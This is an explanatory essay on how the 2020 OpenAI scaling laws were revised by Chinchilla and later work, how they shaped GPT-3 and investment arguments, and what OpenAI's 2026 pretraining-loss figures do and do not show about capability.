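The best-known explanation for the high exponent is the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, lowering the rate to zero over 131 billion tokens. Models usually improve noticeably as the rate falls, so a model measured after 10 billion tokens of that schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was designed to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short training look less effective than it was and helped raise the exponent.

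Diogo Almeida, who worked on language-model optimisation at OpenAI at the time of the 2020 paper, revived the argument in July 2026 in a blog post called *Scaling Laws, Honestly*. He opens by saying that the original law was wrong because of a bug, according to *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a Chinese article about the post from Wallstreetcn. The article attributes the error to the fixed token budget and the falling learning rate, which it says made models appear to have nothing left to learn. Almeida admits that he missed the problem too, and *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* reports that he asked only for a corrective note on the paper.

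The experiments do not support Hoffmann's explanation. Porian and colleagues found that, at the budgets they studied, the best runs in the 2020 setup never used more than 10 billion tokens. By then the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%, so its decay could not have flattened the curves. When they matched the decay to each run, the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57, and they reached Chinchilla's exponent without any decay. In Pearce and Song's small models, using six decay schedules of different lengths for each model size instead of one raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, when it should have fallen if Hoffmann's explanation were right.

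Learning rate decay lowers the loss, and Porian's group found that the benefit persists at larger scales. But it helps models of different sizes by similar amounts, so the best size and the exponent barely change. Hoffmann's team had shown that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best way to divide compute.

Almeida's broader suspicion of the schedule has some merit, since warmup is part of the schedule and did distort the result. Kaplan et al. also said that results "at convergence" barely depended on the schedule. That may well be true, but they recommended stopping long before convergence.

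### What the advice cost

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much extra compute the 2020 rule requires, assuming that Chinchilla's formula is correct. They calculated the loss of a model that follows the rule exactly, then the compute that a Chinchilla-style model would need to reach the same loss. At 10^20 FLOPs, a little over one PF-day, they estimate that the model following the 2020 rule uses 1.2 times as much compute as the Chinchilla-style model. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs (150 PF-days), the ratio is 3.7, and it keeps growing with the budget. They put it below 10 for much of the range that developers use. For comparison, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352 at the 150 PF-day budget.

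These figures depend on Chinchilla's original constants. With the refitted constants, the 3.7 falls to about 2.3. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear whether they did. For Gopher's training compute, the rule gives about 800 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as Gopher had. Applying the same method to Gopher's actual size and amount of training data suggests that training it took two to four times as much compute as was needed to reach its loss.

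That is a large waste for an expensive training run, but no comparable calculation supports the viral headlines about a trillion dollars of wasted compute. The estimate does leave out the extra cost of running oversized models after training, which could be substantial for a popular model.

Chinchilla's rule also doesn't account for the cost of running the model after training. Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than ninety times Chinchilla's ratio, which makes sense only if you count the savings from running a smaller model.

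### Where the paper has partly recovered

The 2020 team's formula for combining parameters and data has aged better than its advice. Videau and colleagues brought back the formula's outer exponent, k, in their Skaling law:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is Chinchilla's formula. On a set of 134 runs, the new formula cut the average error for models beyond the fitted range in both size and data from 5.2% to 0.7%, but that test had only three models. On a larger set of 404 runs, the error fell only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%.

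None of this restores the exponent of 0.73. For a fixed compute budget, the same N and D minimise both the sum in brackets and the whole expression, whatever the value of k. The best model size still grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant when α and β are about equal. But the fitted values of α and β change. Videau and colleagues found that the ratios recommended by the two fitted laws differ more as compute grows, reaching a factor of 100 at the largest budgets they considered.

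The case for very large models is stronger when new text runs out. Both the 2020 rule and Chinchilla's assume that a developer can always get more data. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the dataset fixed and trains models on it several times. Larger models then overfit unless the developer also increases weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero.

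Vegesna and colleagues at Q Labs fitted rules for how much weight decay to use and for averaging the predictions of several models. With these changes, the loss kept falling as compute grew on a fixed dataset. For 5 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's ratio gives 250 billion parameters. At 10^29 FLOPs, the Q Labs law gives nearly 2 quadrillion, about 7,000 times as many, counted across all the models being averaged.

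The 2020 rule gives a similar answer for that budget, about 5 quadrillion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since Kaplan's team thought small amounts of data were best even when more was available, while Q Labs recommends huge models because there is no more data to use. The Q Labs figure is an enormous extrapolation. Q Labs checked its weight-decay and learning-rate rules at up to 16 times the compute used to fit them, and some of those fits used datasets of only 50 million tokens. The general advice to use a larger model is more believable than the exact size, because a developer with spare compute and no new text has few other ways to use the compute in pretraining.

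## How did the paper help to justify GPT-3 and later spending?

The scaling paper's clearest documented influence is on GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. All ten people who wrote the scaling paper are among the 31 who wrote the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In its list of contributions, Brown, Mann and colleagues credit Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about model size and data. The influence on investors is harder to trace. The case for spending also requires a link between loss and ability, which the scaling paper did not establish.

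### What GPT-3 took from the scaling laws

Brown and colleagues cited the scaling paper as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was then usual. One of their smaller models, with about 3 billion parameters, took roughly as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 Facebook model with 355 million. Brown's team chose the models' proportions to suit the layout of their hardware, because Kaplan's team had found that shape mattered little. They used the noise measurement from McCandlish's earlier work to set the batch size, which was 3.2 million tokens for the largest model.

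They also used GPT-3 to test the laws. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The lowest loss at each level of compute closely followed

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

with C in PF-days. The exponent is almost the same as the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues had found on different training text. The trend continued for another two orders of magnitude in compute with only small deviations, and at GPT-3's budget the line gives a loss of about 1.73 nats. This was a genuine extrapolation, since the largest model in the scaling paper had 1.5 billion parameters.

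GPT-3's performance on individual tasks was much less regular, and nobody could have predicted the following two results from the loss curve. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while the next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was right only about half the time. But on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing.

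### GPT-3's budget under the 2020 rule

Training GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or 3.14 × 10^23, which is 3,640 PF-days. The 2020 rule takes the minimum compute, C_min, as its input. A run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum, so C_min is about 1,820 PF-days. The rule then gives

- N = 1.3 billion × 1,820^0.73, or about 310 billion parameters
- D = 20 billion × 1,820^0.27, or about 150 billion tokens

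| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan's rule | 310 billion | 150 billion | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla's rule | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 20 |

OpenAI therefore followed the paper's advice to favor large models, but only in part. GPT-3 had a little over half the recommended number of parameters, so by the paper's formula it should have needed about 23% more compute than a model of the ideal size to reach the same loss. It still had more than three times as many parameters as it would have had under Chinchilla's rule.

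The result depends on the assumed batch size. At GPT-3's loss, the 2020 formula gives a critical batch size of about 14 million tokens, and GPT-3's batches were well below that. Applying the formula to the actual batch size puts C_min at about 3,000 PF-days and the recommended model at about 450 billion parameters, which makes OpenAI's choice of model size look even more cautious. The team also trained all eight models on the same number of tokens, whereas under the rule the smaller ones would have been trained on far fewer.

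### The argument for spending

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before the paper appeared, so the published laws cannot explain that decision. The belief that scale improves models also predates the paper. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017. By the time Microsoft announced a much larger investment in January 2023, it could also consider the success of ChatGPT.

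The paper gave executives a curve they could extend before spending money on a larger model. Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, made this kind of argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that scaling up training gives smoothly better results across cognitive tasks, with the illustration that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He gave this as a reason why companies invest so heavily. A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* that developers can apparently "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", citing scaling laws as evidence. Both men were raising money for their companies and wrote five years after the paper, so their essays are better evidence of how the laws came to be used to justify spending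 than of what first persuaded anyone to spend.

The argument for spending more was that loss falls predictably as compute grows, and that a model with a lower loss can do more. Developers could therefore expect to get a more capable model by paying for more compute.

Kaplan and colleagues supplied evidence only for the claim about loss. In the introduction, they observed that most reasoning tasks can be expressed in language, which is a reason to care about language models, but they made no claim about general intelligence. In the discussion, they said it would be important to investigate whether a lower loss leads to better performance on relevant tasks. They compared loss to the size of an economy, whose smooth growth doesn't show which inventions are behind it.

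The argument also depends on the new abilities being worth their price. Under the compute law, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, but the value of that reduction depends on what the model can do afterwards. The law counts arithmetic operations rather than dollars, so cheaper chips can lower the price of the same reduction.

### Forecasting loss and test scores

OpenAI made a more demanding forecast for GPT-4. According to its March 2023 technical report, it fitted a power law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase that was not in the training data. It made this accurate prediction shortly after training began, without using partial results from the run. Unlike the 2020 formulas, this one included a floor for the loss.

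OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The average was predictable even though performance on some individual problems worsened with scale before it improved.

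Krajewski's team, at Apple, looked for a similar rule across twelve benchmarks. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and found that at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, accuracy Q follows

−ln Q = A / C^α

where A and α are different for each benchmark. At 50% accuracy, −ln Q is 0.69. If extra compute halves that, accuracy rises to 71%, and halving it again gives 84%. For multiple-choice tests, the team first adjusted the scores so that guessing counted as zero.

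To test the formula, they fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, but by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting accuracy directly from compute also worked better than predicting the loss first and then converting it to accuracy, because the two-step method accumulates errors from both steps.

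This is good evidence that more compute raises benchmark accuracy predictably, and the forecast doesn't require predicting loss first. But the extrapolation was modest, and the largest run used roughly an eighth of GPT-3's training compute. The team also fitted each curve only to models that scored at least five points above chance, so a developer can't use this method to foresee an ability that no small model yet shows. Such abilities are a large part of what investors in frontier models hope to get.

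### OpenAI's loss figures

Companies stopped publishing this kind of data for their best models, so for several years outsiders could not follow the loss curve. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures for models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that training a model is equivalent to training a compressor. If a model assigns probability p to the next token, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means smaller files. He thinks most other AI methods harness the intelligence that this process creates.

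The figures measure loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's code that the models had not seen in training. They are not comparable with GPT-3's 1.73 nats on ordinary text, because code is more predictable. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. His forecast assumes that particular abilities appear at particular losses, a much stronger claim than any in the 2020 paper.

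Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the series for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses by date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

There are some doubts about the measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that it is unclear whether the figures were corrected for this. A tokenizer that splits text into fewer, longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some progress. The test set was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come partly from how OpenAI measured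 it.

The chart plots loss against time, not compute, so even perfect measurements would not test the 2020 compute law. If that law held exactly for this code, with its exponent of 0.050, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.878 in one year would require 1.6 times as much compute, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.744 would require about 45 times as much. These multiples are only illustrations, since the law comes from web text and sets no minimum loss above zero. A company that barely increased the compute in its training runs for two years and then increased it enormously would produce a sharp bend in the chart without any change in the law. Better algorithms or data could produce the same bend with no extra compute.

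OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, as LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*. The timing fits a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, close to the bend. gw considers this the leading explanation, but not an established fact. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to settle the question. OpenAI's figures show that its pretraining is still improving, but they can't show whether the return on compute matches what the scaling law predicts.

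### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pachocki published the figures partly to propose that companies slow development together. They would agree on limits for loss and other measures, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 4 December Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's loss curve and some objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks.

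Pretraining loss alone does not explain the differences in capability among OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and its successor o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A Chinese summary of Kaplan's post, 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), adds o1, an earlier reasoning model, which scored 142.5. All three had losses between 0.902 and 0.904. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3.

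GPT-4.5 still beat GPT-4o by ten points, as one would expect if a lower loss helps when the later training is similar. But o1 beat GPT-4o by 15.5 points with almost no change in loss. A buyer who knew only the loss would therefore have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o1 and o3.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate the two sources of progress in open-weight models. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its pretraining loss and release date. At the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. The result was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's code test favours recent models.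 Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to closed models.

Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that developers began to use more of it at about the same time as they gave models more compute to answer each question and had them write out their reasoning. The effects of these changes are hard to separate. All of them cost money, so a version of the investment argument could still apply, but the 2020 curves don't predict the return on that spending.

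In 2026 the mismatch seems to have reversed. OpenAI's pretraining loss suddenly fell much faster, but two broad capability indexes, ECI and MCI, showed no corresponding change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Whatever the cause, a given drop in loss does not bring a fixed gain in ability, even within one company.

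### An advocate and a critic

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the best-known case for the ambitious reading in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began soon after GPT-3 appeared. He argued that a model first lowers its loss by learning easy things such as spelling and grammar, and can then improve only by learning whatever else helps it predict words, including facts, reasoning and the intentions of people in a story. On this view, if a simple architecture keeps improving with scale, larger models trained on enough data and tasks should develop increasingly sophisticated behaviour without anyone designing it.

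Branwen's expectation of large further gains has held up very well, far better than the view, common in 2020, that GPT-3 was an expensive curiosity. The part about prediction alone has a more mixed record. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's figures show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of the company's progress came from later training and reasoning. Branwen's hypothesis was broad enough to include training on tasks as well as text, but an investor who took it to mean that only a lower pretraining loss mattered would have missed much of that progress.

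The psychologist Gary Marcus attacked the argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 article in the magazine *Nautilus*. He objected to the work of Kaplan's team because the measures that improved with scale did not, in his view, capture genuine comprehension. He also said that scaling laws, like Moore's law about the number of transistors on a chip, were observations that might stop holding, not laws of nature.

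Marcus was right that loss is a poor substitute for a measure of ability, and that the scaling laws were empirical observations, which Kaplan's team had said they could not explain. But deep learning did not hit a wall. Models gained abilities far beyond those of 2022, and OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster in 2026 than when he wrote. He had warned that a better score might hide a lack of understanding, but o1 and o3 became much more capable with little change in pretraining loss.
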